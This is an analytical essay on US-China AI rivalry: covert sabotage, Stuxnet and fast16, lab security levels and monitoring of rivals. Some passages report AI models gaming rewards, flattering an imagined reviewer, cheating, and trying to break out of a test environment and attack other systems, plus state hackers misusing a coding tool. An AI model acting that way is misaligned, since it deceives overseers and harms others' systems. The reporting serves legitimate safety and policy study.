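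Chinese leaders do not yet seem to hold the belief that would make an attack tempting. Delaney reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear skeptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr says most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might even be content for the United States to reach AGI first, expecting to steal or copy the technology and put it to better use. Sabotage would then be counterproductive, because it would slow the project China planned to copy.

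That would leave a contest dominated by espionage, which is easier to sustain than sabotage. But the calm could end quickly. Mazarr says a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could force one or both governments to confront the possibility of strategic defeat.

### One side gets there first

The covert contest could also end because it fails to stop anyone. A government that fears sabotage has reason to hide its most advanced project, and its rival may learn of a breakthrough only when it is too late to respond. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published an argument that the prize for being first makes it rational for both sides to sprint toward AGI. Each government may launch an unfinished AGI that it knows is unsafe because it fears defeat more than an accident. Sabotage would do little in such a race except give both sides a reason to hurry.

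The argument depends on the winner gaining a large and lasting lead. *Against racing to AGI* questions this with a hypothetical scale of AI capability. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but might not be able to dominate one at level 29. If it could not, reaching level 30 first would matter little, and a country would need a much larger lead to win outright.

The leader in an AI race may find it hard to pull far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a rival can steal a model's weights or train its own system on the leader's outputs, and that catching up may be cheaper than advancing the frontier. In 2025 they cited a five-level security scale whose top level means protection against the most determined state attackers. AI companies generally stood at level two or three. Poor security would make theft easier and a breakout less likely.

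Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, also expect leads to be short and uncertain. They assume that the major powers will reach important milestones close together and that commercial companies will publicize their breakthroughs. But they recognize that the visible commercial work could serve as cover for military projects. A government that kept its best system secret would undermine their expectation.

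A very rapid breakout might leave no government in charge. If AI systems improved each other so quickly that their makers lost control, the covert contest would end without a winning state, as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

### Both sides protect their projects

Some of the people who worry most about war want sabotage to stop working. Frelinger and Mueller call their strategy AGI Rideout, a term borrowed from nuclear planning, where a force "rides out" an attack if it survives and can still respond. The strategy aims to avoid strategic disaster on the path to AGI, whatever form that path takes, and to leave decision-makers with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. To that end, it recommends resilient industry and defenses against AI-enabled weapons.

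Resilience makes sabotage less useful, but it doesn't remove the fear that motivates it. The Rideout strategy is meant to reduce that fear by countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. If a country can defend itself against whatever a more advanced rival builds, losing the race will harm it less, and its leaders will have less reason to attack. The hardening argument assumes that leaders remain afraid after they lose their covert options, so whether hardening calms or inflames the rivalry depends largely on whether countermeasures can keep up with the rival's weapons.

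Mazarr proposes something similar under the name Resilient Equilibrium. Besides pledges of restraint, it calls for better intelligence on Chinese progress and enough American investment to avoid falling decisively behind. It centers on resilience throughout society, including stronger infrastructure and preparations for operating when systems fail. He expects the greatest dangers to come from a growing number of separate incidents, such as an individual using AI to make a pathogen or a model causing harm that nobody intended. Attacking a rival's laboratories would do little about such incidents. RAND (2026) adds the economic argument that AI's value to a country will depend on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. A government would therefore have some reason to invest in resilience even without a rival.

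The rivals might even want each other's projects to be secure. Brundage compares this to nuclear command systems. The United States and China can each imagine wanting to break into the other's, but on the whole each would rather the other kept firm control of its nuclear weapons. Poorly protected AI would also be available to terrorists and smaller states. Brundage suspects that real security may be so hard that rivals will have to develop and test designs openly together, or else both remain insecure.

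The main difficulty with protection is that it is expensive from the start, while its benefits are uncertain. Mueller expects American companies to resist measures that slow their work, and the government has limited power over them. Protection also conflicts with reassurance, because under MAIM a country should leave its projects exposed, and it cannot do that while making them hard to attack.

### Both sides hold back

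Mutual restraint would be the most direct way to end the sabotage. Mazarr proposes mutual promises between Washington and Beijing, but admits that the two trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He treats the promises as a base for further measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

Promises to refrain from covert sabotage are unusually hard to check, since a government could suspect cheating after every failed training run. Root (2026) models the AGI race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that a single round favors mutual sabotage, even though both sides would do better by cooperating.

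Vaynman and Volpe doubt that traditional arms control could restrain AI, because inspectors would need access to secrets that no government wants to reveal. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks. This could make a rival's civilian datacenters look less threatening, though it would not prohibit sabotage.

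Positive incentives might also help. Mueller mentions joint AI development and technology exchange between American and Chinese firms. He argues that such incentives work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave. He warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals believe actions over words, so a country racing hard to win would struggle to seem harmless.

Rivals may also refrain from sabotage without an agreement if neither thinks it is in a race for dominance. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* cited research that found little evidence in China's rhetoric or investments that it was racing to AGI, and warned that an American race could provoke China to start one. A government that did not fear losing would have little reason to sabotage its rival, but it would still want to know what the rival was doing. Mazarr's own plan calls for as much intelligence on China's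 AI programs as possible, so even a successful pledge against sabotage would leave both countries spying on each other.

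## How much Stuxnet and fast16 achieved

Covert sabotage is worth repeating only if it delays the target by a useful amount. Writers on AI usually cite Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, as evidence that sabotage can do this. In April 2026 researchers disclosed a second case, a tool from about 2005 called fast16, which secretly altered the results of engineering simulations. Stuxnet probably set Iran back a few months at most, and nobody has been able to measure how much fast16 set back its victims.

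### The attack on Natanz

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Lightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and further enrichment makes it usable in bombs. Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, often broke without interference, so a saboteur could hide a good deal of damage among the ordinary failures. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, put the failure rate at up to ten percent a year.

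The United States and Israel created Stuxnet, according to the journalist Kim Zetter in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), though neither government has officially admitted it. In November 2005 the attackers registered the internet domains they would use to communicate with Stuxnet. Early in 2006 they tested it in the United States and showed the results to President George W. Bush, who authorized the operation. A mole working for Dutch intelligence installed it at Natanz in the fall of 2007.

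The version he installed closed valves in some of the plant's cascades, the groups of 164 connected centrifuges through which the gas flows, raising the pressure inside the centrifuges. It also took over the monitoring system, so the operators saw nothing wrong. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) notes that this version attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a module. That could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

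A later version, from 2009, attacked the motors instead. It briefly drove the centrifuges far above their normal speed, and about a month later it slowed them sharply, each time turning off the warnings to the staff. Natanz's control systems had no internet connection, so the program had to spread from one ordinary computer to another until somebody carried it inside on a removable drive. It also spread well beyond Iran. A security firm in Belarus found it in June 2010, after it had gone undetected for nearly three years and had begun crashing computers outside the plant.

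### What Iran lost, and what it went on producing

Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed at Natanz in November 2009, the most up to that point. Sometime in the next three months, the plant's second module suffered a major failure. The inspectors' next report showed 11 of the module's 18 cascades disconnected. Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 machines, more than a tenth of the total. At the usual failure rate, a plant of that size would lose at most about 870 a year.

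Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable but uncertain explanation. Iran might have built that module badly, and the inspectors did not know which type of equipment controlled the motors at Natanz. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

The plant's output is harder to reconcile with a serious setback. Its production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly in the three months when the centrifuges were failing, and stayed at the higher level for months afterward. Albright and colleagues point out that this was still far below what the machines were designed to produce. Iran was also using more uranium gas for each kilogram of enriched uranium, which suggests that the centrifuges were running inefficiently. Output may therefore have grown less than it would have without Stuxnet,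 a loss that the rising totals would hide.

Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Iran built most of that stockpile in the years when Stuxnet was active or had just come to light.

### How long the delay lasted

Early accounts reported that Stuxnet had a large effect. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* cited a January 2011 *New York Times* report that the program had significantly disrupted and thereby delayed Iran's nuclear work. Analysts lowered most of their estimates of the effect as they went through the inspectors' data.

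David Albright and colleagues at his institute first wrote that the attackers failed if they meant to destroy every centrifuge quickly, but may have succeeded, "at least temporarily", if they meant to destroy a limited number while staying hidden. A later assessment by the institute, quoted in the Iran Times, gave the losses more weight because Iran might have been nearing the limit of how many IR-1 centrifuges it could build. If so, each lost centrifuge would be hard to replace, and the damage would appear years later as a shortage.

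Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, was much more skeptical. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she called the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She judged the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed, and thought that in hindsight it might have benefited Tehran overall. The Cato Institute suggests this could have happened because the attacks spurred Iran to increase production. The inspectors' figures support Barzashka against claims that Stuxnet crippled the plant. They give less support to the idea that Iran gained from it, because nobody knows how fast production would have grown without the attack.

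Jon Lindsay, one of the scholars who later argued that gray-zone conflict is a sign of working deterrence, took a view between these two. In his 2013 article "Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare", he concluded that the attack produced, at best, "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". He also thought the case showed that such attacks are hard to carry out and add a little to the power of states that are already strong.

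In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back by fewer than three months and probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran. Breaking into a computer network is fairly cheap, but getting a particular machine to fail in a particular way requires knowing how it works. Much of that knowledge, such as how Iran controlled pressure in its centrifuges, was not generally stored on computers. The attackers needed spies on the ground to get it, which was expensive and risky.

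Slayton does not conclude that such attacks are irrational, because both sides valued the outcome of Iran's nuclear program so highly that they saw the benefits of attacking and defending as far greater than the costs. A government that thinks a rival's AI could decide the future of the world would be even less put off by an unfavorable cost ratio.

How much the attackers achieved also depends on what they wanted. According to Zetter, they hoped to slow enrichment in small steps and buy time to get Iran back into negotiations. Iran agreed to freeze parts of its program in November 2013. By then Stuxnet had been public for more than three years and Iran's stockpile was close to its peak for the period, so the delay itself cannot have contributed much to the agreement.

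Some scholars are more interested in the gap between Stuxnet's reputation and its results than in the results themselves. Aanonsen (2025), in *Stuxnet, revisited (again)*, argues that politics helped create the strategic importance people attach to cyber operations, and that Western policy has rested partly on an imagined idea of their usefulness. Writers on AI who cite Stuxnet as proof that sabotage works may be relying on its reputation.

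### Why stealth limits the damage

Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, has a general explanation for results like these. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, treats hacking as a form of subversion, like the older work of spies and saboteurs, who also exploit an enemy's own systems. Such operations trade off three things against each other:

- speed, meaning how quickly the attacker can prepare and carry out the operation
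- intensity, meaning how much damage it does
- control, meaning how well the attacker can keep the effects to what it intended

An attacker that improves its speed, the size of its effects, or its control over them tends to lose on the other two. It needs time to learn how a system works and find its weaknesses, so hurrying raises the chance that something goes wrong. Larger effects are also more likely to attract attention. Maschmeyer tested this theory on Russia's hacking of Ukraine and found that the tradeoffs limited the hacking's usefulness.

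Being noticed matters so much because the victim can then respond fairly simply. In an essay for Lawfare, Maschmeyer explains that once a government discovers a hacking operation, it can revoke the stolen passwords, fix the weakness and remove the malicious software, much as it would arrest a spy.

Stuxnet's history fits the theory well. Preparations took two years, and the first version did its damage quietly. *More on Stuxnet* (2013), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems. Langner found it strange that the more sophisticated attack came first, while the simpler one years later was discovered "in comparatively short order". The later version spread much more widely, and the attackers lost control of where it went.

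Jason Healey (2022) objects that the theory's conclusion, that cyber operations have limited use in practice, ignores several key factors. The trilemma is also more convincing as a description of tradeoffs than as a fixed limit. A state with more skill, or with AI that finds weaknesses in days, might achieve more speed, damage and control at once than Stuxnet did. But the defender would probably have similar AI, and would still need to find the intruder only once.

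### A tool that falsified calculations

SentinelLABS, the research team of the company SentinelOne, disclosed fast16 in *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026). Fast16's main components date from the summer of 2005. Nearly a decade before the disclosure, somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files against many antivirus programs. Only one of those programs ever flagged it as malicious. Zetter reports that a SentinelOne researcher, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, came across the file in 2019, and that he and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk worked out its purpose years later, with the help of AI.

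Fast16 altered certain calculation programs as the computer loaded them, so that they ran normally but gave wrong answers. It also copied itself across the local network, so that an engineer who checked a result on another computer would get a wrong answer there too. It did not install itself on machines where it detected common security software.

To identify fast16's targets, SentinelLABS searched a large collection of old software for code that the tool would recognize. The best matches were LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions, PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings, and MOHID, which models the movement of water. At about the same time, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis, found that once triggered, the tool replaced the program's real output with values from a curve fixed in advance. The analyst guessed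 that the simulation concerned the strength of materials, and doubted that anyone would ever identify the target.

A month later another security company did identify it. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirms LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, as targets. The tool interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and mainly when the simulated material reached a density that uranium reaches only when a shock wave compresses it. Those conditions point to the design of a nuclear bomb, in which explosives squeeze a uranium core. The tool then lowered the reported pressures, slightly at first and more as the simulated core became denser.

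### What researchers can prove about fast16

The code is fairly firm evidence of fast16's purpose. Its author, its victim and what it achieved can only be inferred, and the evidence is strongest for the author and weakest for what it achieved.

The best clue to who wrote fast16 is a file that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017 from a collection of US National Security Agency (NSA) tools. The file lists software that NSA hackers might find on a computer they had broken into, so that they could avoid interfering with friendly operations. The note beside fast16 is "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA therefore knew about fast16 and probably considered it friendly, but the note does not prove that the agency wrote it. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. Zetter writes that the United States, Israel or another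 ally was likely responsible.

Albright told Zetter that the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium all point to Iran, but he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. A US intelligence assessment of 2007 concluded that Iran had stopped its work on nuclear weapons in 2003, two years before the date on the tool. Israeli and German intelligence agencies believed that the work resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it did, on a much smaller scale and with computer simulations instead of physical tests. If he is right, fast16 attacked almost the only way Iran had left of checking its designs. If the American assessment was right, Iran may have had very little weapons work left for fast16 to delay.

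Researchers disagree about whether the errors would have made designs look better or worse than they were. Reversemode guessed that a design would look stronger than it was and fail later. Albright thinks sound designs would have looked like failures, so the engineers would have added explosives or changed their mathematics to fix a problem that did not exist. "The effect would be to waste time, resources, and lower the overall morale," he told Zetter. He highly doubts that the false numbers were ever used in a real device. Symantec leaves open whether the results looked like false successes, false failures or simple anomalies, and says an expert might have noticed inconsistencies.

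One detail suggests that the engineers noticed something. Fast16 could recognize up to ten versions of the simulation programs, and the attackers seem to have added support for one older version after adding support for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers got strange results, blamed the new version and went back to the old one, and that the attackers then added support for it. Symantec calls the evidence anecdotal, but if this is what happened, the sabotage wasted the engineers' time and the attackers were watching closely enough to keep up.

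This evidence does not show how long the sabotage delayed either weapons program. International inspectors counted centrifuges at Natanz every few months, yet experts still disagree widely about how much Stuxnet achieved. For fast16, no outsiders counted the hours that weapon designers lost to bad simulations. Symantec considers it likely that fast16 delayed a bomb. That is a reasonable judgment of what the tool could do, but no public evidence shows that a delay occurred.

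### How a Chinese security firm read the disclosure

Within days, the Chinese cybersecurity company Antiy published a long reply, *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which praises the technical work but attacks the reasons for publishing it. The disclosure came when talks in the Middle East had nearly collapsed and a new American and Israeli war against Iran seemed possible. Antiy argues that SentinelOne was helping to stage a "military parade" of American cyber power, meant to persuade Iran and other adversaries that they could not defend themselves. It also accuses SentinelOne of profiting from American government contracts.

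Antiy offers no direct evidence that the US government arranged the timing, and security companies often save their best findings for conferences, as SentinelOne did here. Some of Antiy's other points are stronger. It objects that SentinelLABS dated fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet by comparing the year fast16 was built with the year Stuxnet was discovered. The attackers began preparing Stuxnet in 2005, so the gap was much shorter. Zetter also treats the two as parts of the same campaign.

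The firm Antiy distinguishes Stuxnet's "hard kill", which breaks machines, from fast16's "soft kill", which leads engineers into bad decisions. Antiy considers the soft kill more dangerous because the victim might not see the harm for years, and would then first suspect incompetent designers or poor materials. It also argues that fast16 was an attack by the US military's own definitions, which distinguish spying on a network from manipulating its data.

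Symantec's findings make it unlikely that China was a victim. It had looked like a possible one because PKPM, which has a very large share of the Chinese market, was on an earlier list of targets. Antiy, writing before Symantec narrowed that list, concluded from PKPM's inclusion that the attackers wanted to weaken buildings and dams. Even if China was not a victim, its engineers now have a documented case of a tool, probably American, that falsified calculations for years without being caught. A Chinese laboratory whose training run goes wrong for no obvious reason has more cause to suspect Washington than it had before April 2026.

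### From centrifuges to training runs

Fast16 is a closer precedent than Stuxnet for secretly degrading an AI model, because it corrupted computations and left the machines intact, whereas Stuxnet used computers to break machines. SentinelLABS calls fast16 a harbinger of attacks on very expensive computing work of national importance, which would include training a leading AI model. With both fast16 and sabotaged AI training, engineers see a disappointing result from a complicated process, and it could have several innocent explanations.

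Slayton's argument about cost may apply less strongly to AI projects. Stuxnet was expensive largely because knowledge about the centrifuges was not stored on computers. An AI project keeps more of its working knowledge in code and records that a hacker could steal, so preparing an attack might be cheaper. But fast16 also attacked pure computation, and it still took what Vikram Thakur of Symantec described to Zetter as a massive human effort, because its developers had to understand the physics of a nuclear explosion. Secretly spoiling a training run would similarly require people who understand how AI models learn.

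Three months meant little to a nuclear program that had been running for many years, but the same delay would matter more in an AI race. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese project is only two months behind the American one by August 2027, so a three-month delay to the American project would change which country was ahead. But about four years passed between the registration of Stuxnet's domains and the loss of the thousand centrifuges. The plant at Natanz changed slowly enough for the attack to still work, whereas an AI project would replace its models several times in that period. Fast16 offers some evidence that saboteurs can keep up with a changing target, since its developers adapted it to successive versions of the software it targeted.

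Secrecy gave the attackers time. Stuxnet was inside Natanz for nearly three years, and fast16 went without a public explanation for about two decades. But to stay hidden, the attackers behind Stuxnet had to keep the damage small enough to pass for normal breakage. Secrecy also meant that the attackers could hope to slow Iran but not to warn it, so neither tool is a precedent for the deterrence that MAIM relies on.

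Discovery ended most of Stuxnet's usefulness as a weapon and gave other governments a model to copy. Albright and colleagues worried as early as 2010 that countries hostile to the United States might feel justified in attacking American power grids, perhaps with a modified version of the same code. Iran later retaliated with its own cyberattacks, and the United States and Israel eventually bombed its nuclear sites after sabotage had failed to stop the program.

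Exposure gave the attackers one advantage. Albright's institute, in the assessment quoted by the Iran Times, thought Iran must have felt more vulnerable once it saw how much foreign spies knew about Natanz. Zetter writes that Iranian engineers lost confidence in their equipment and began to suspect sabotage behind any glitch. A laboratory that suspects sabotage has to test everything, including the parts nobody has touched, and this work continues long after the malicious program is gone. However, the same checks make the next attack harder.

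## Whether AI projects can be sabotaged repeatedly and watched reliably

Unlike the plant at Natanz, AI laboratories change their code, data and models every few months and save copies of their work. A state that wanted to hold back a rival's AI would probably have to break in repeatedly, and it would need to know which of the rival's projects was worth attacking. By the end of 2026, it looked feasible for a capable state to break into American AI companies, but much harder to keep one behind for long or to be sure it had picked the right one.

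### What a saboteur could reach

In *Security*, a talk on protecting datacenters and models, Thiergart (2025) described the weak points of an AI project. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people from across the industry who want American laboratories to be able to withstand the best state hackers. Many of the laboratories' engineers are not US citizens, and the government takes too long to grant security clearances. Compartmentalizing information as secret programs do would slow research too much. The industry also has no time to move its supply chain to the United States, so its chips and other equipment will continue to pass through foreign hands. Saboteurs might also tamper with a model or its training data.

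Power and cooling are partly outside a laboratory's control, but damage to them is hard to hide, so a covert saboteur would be more interested in people, data and code. The ideas behind a better training method may fit in a few lines of code, and a rival that steals them also learns how to plan what Thiergart calls "more informed sabotage attacks".

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting the training of one of its AI models. The company said that online accounts had exaggerated the damage. There was no sign that a foreign state was involved.

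Outsiders have also gained some of the access that sabotage would require. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how Hacktron, a small security startup, broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts. The intruders reached the company's internal code and submitted a harmless change as proof. Submitting a change is still a long way from getting it past reviewers and into a training run.

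### Why interference can pass for a mistake

AI training often goes wrong without sabotage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes examples. Much of a model's later training consists of practice tasks, which Anthropic calls environments, in which the model earns a reward for doing well. In spring 2026, the company was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use for faults, which ranged from wrong settings to rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid, and traced this to several wrong settings in code that had grown messy over time.

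These faults were accidental, but if one practice task in ten is already faulty, a deliberate fault is easy to mistake for another accident. Anthropic's staff also sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms when the tasks really were flawed. A laboratory with worse monitoring would be less likely to distinguish sabotage from accidents.

Besides wasting time, hidden faults in a rival's training might make its AI more dangerous, to the saboteur as well as to its makers. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its flawed tasks, and in simulations the model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated computer systems belonging to others. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a rival's loss of control of its AI as one of the two dangers that would justify sabotage, so careless sabotage could cause one of the dangers it was meant to prevent.

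### Why the victim may recover

Laboratories save copies of a model during training so they can return to an earlier one if something goes wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was learning to please an imagined reviewer and to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company rolled training back three days, changed the tasks and resumed. If a saboteur had caused the problem, it would have delayed the project by about three days.

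A hidden attack wastes roughly the work done between the start of the damage and its discovery, plus the time spent on repairs. Suppose saboteurs attack once every 60 days and each attack sets the project back three days. The project then runs 5 percent slower. To cause the 25 percent slowdown that Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, each attack would have to set the project back 15 days, so the victim would probably have to miss the damage for a week or two every time. Restoring a saved copy does not help if the laboratory made the copy after the damage began.

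Detection is improving, but there is also more to check. Anthropic did not notice that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to cheating until late in its training. Anthropic has since gone from using a handful of automated checks to reviewing every practice task before and during a training run, but by spring 2026 even that system was under strain.

A company with several datacenters could also move its work after an attack on one of them, if it had spare chips. But protection and repair take resources away from other work. During a 2026 effort to improve security, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training.

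Thiergart is less confident about recovery. During an intelligence recursion, a laboratory that lost a few weeks might never catch up, and nobody knows how long the critical period would be. She also thinks that sabotage too gradual to notice could set a project back substantially. A laboratory could restore its model within days and still fall behind its rivals. If she is right, the value of a small delay depends on when it happens, and a rational saboteur would spend years spying extensively and doing very little damage, saving its access for when a delay would matter most.

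### The five security levels

The usual standard for judging a laboratory's defenses is a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report, they identified 38 distinct ways to get at a model's weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each, and used this to define five security levels.

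| Level | Attackers whom a laboratory at this level should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is easiest |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those agencies, in most of their top-priority operations |

Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in how badly the attacker wants to get in. A government that believed a rival was close to superintelligence would surely make getting in a top priority, so level 4 might not be enough in a real race.

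In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3, with a few using some level 4 measures and others well behind. By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly level 3. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report and the companies' responses. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August the company had already described state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no leading developer, itself included, could yet stop them.

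The ratings come from different people using different evidence, so they are a poor guide to small changes. But they all indicate that no leading American company can reliably keep out a determined state.

Companies plan to do better, but mostly without firm commitments. AI Lab Watch says Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection of about level 4 once humans are mostly out of AI research, but complains that these are only recommendations and that outsiders can't check them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for level 5, assumes attackers whose skills are years ahead of anything public. Thiergart said in 2025 that industry and government needed to reach that level together within one to two years. She left open how they could do so that quickly, and whether a laboratory with that much protection could still serve customers.

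Level 3 meets Barnett and Scher's condition for a lasting sabotage regime, that security keeps out criminals and terrorists but not rival states. Nobody designed it to do so, and the match may not last.

The levels also have gaps because they cover only the weights, a few files that a laboratory can lock away. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to research ideas and lists 44 ways to steal them. These ideas are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and somebody can sometimes pass them on in a short conversation. No comparable scale measures how well a laboratory would withstand sabotage of its power supply or data, and Chinese companies have no comparable public ratings. AI Frontiers expects Chinese laboratories to be harder to infiltrate because they work closely with a government that can watch people much more freely.

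### What a rival can see

A state also has to know when to act. In their 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher thought rivals could probably see each other's projects fairly well, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, though they warned that this might change. AI Frontiers is more pessimistic, because satellites and trade records can reveal that a rival has built a large datacenter but not whether it is being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions.

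AI Frontiers gives four reasons why this observability problem is hard to solve. Chips, computing power and datacenters are unreliable signs of progress, since better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data can matter as much and are hard for outsiders to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress may also come in bursts too short for spies to report on. Many laboratories, each with several sites, have to be watched at once. Spying is also provocative, because an agent who monitors a laboratory is well placed to steal from it.

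American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and order sabotage. They might also miss a new kind of model until it was too late.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose one of a rival's 20 large datacenters houses a dangerous project, and spies recognize the dangerous one 80 percent of the time but wrongly suspect each harmless one 10 percent of the time. On average they will flag 0.8 dangerous sites and 1.9 harmless ones, so about 70 percent of the sites they report will be harmless. A government that attacked every suspected site would mostly hit datacenters doing ordinary business. Requiring more certainty before attacking would mean missing more dangerous projects, and a government that thought a missed project meant permanent defeat would probably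 prefer the false alarms.

The most advanced models have also become harder for rivals to observe. Companies used to reveal their best models by selling them, but Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed a model, known only as Model 2, that the company would use internally and not release. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the document, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8 percent for the earlier Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. These scores are close to what a rival watching for an intelligence recursion would most want to know, and the rival learned them only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

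Such disclosure is one possible remedy, but it comes some weeks late and covers only what a company decides to reveal, and a hostile government has little reason to believe it. Under MAIM, a state that expects sabotage also has an incentive to understate its progress, and AI Frontiers predicts that it will do this by spreading false information.

Governments can test publicly released models to learn roughly how far apart they are, but not to learn what a company is keeping back. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026 whose weights anyone can download, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as an American model released in February.

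AI Frontiers recommends that governments track more signs, including talent, energy use and new algorithms, and agree in advance on what would count as crossing a line. But watching algorithms requires people or software inside the laboratory, so better observation would require more of the espionage that AI Frontiers describes as destabilizing. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI will one day verify what a datacenter is doing without exposing its secrets. AI Frontiers argues that the tools do not exist and might arrive only after the most dangerous developments.

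### What states have done so far

The best-proven cases are thefts. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took more than 500 documents on chip design from the company, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Thiergart used the theft as a warning because most people regard Google as a leader in security. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about the company's technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions the breach but does not connect it to any state.

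In 2026, contractors misused Anthropic's models by exploiting a flaw to obtain an access key. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they took no weights and never reached the company's core networks. This was a breach of trust by workers, and there is no reason to think a government was behind it.

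The American AI company Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated its coding tool in September 2025 to attack roughly 30 organizations worldwide, including large technology companies, and got into a few of them. The hackers were after information, and Anthropic did not describe rival AI projects as their particular target.

Accusations between governments are harder to judge. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted abilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials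 had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. It noted that distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

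Distillation is much closer to espionage than to sabotage because it damages nothing. Like theft, it gives the country that is behind a reason to leave its rival's models intact.

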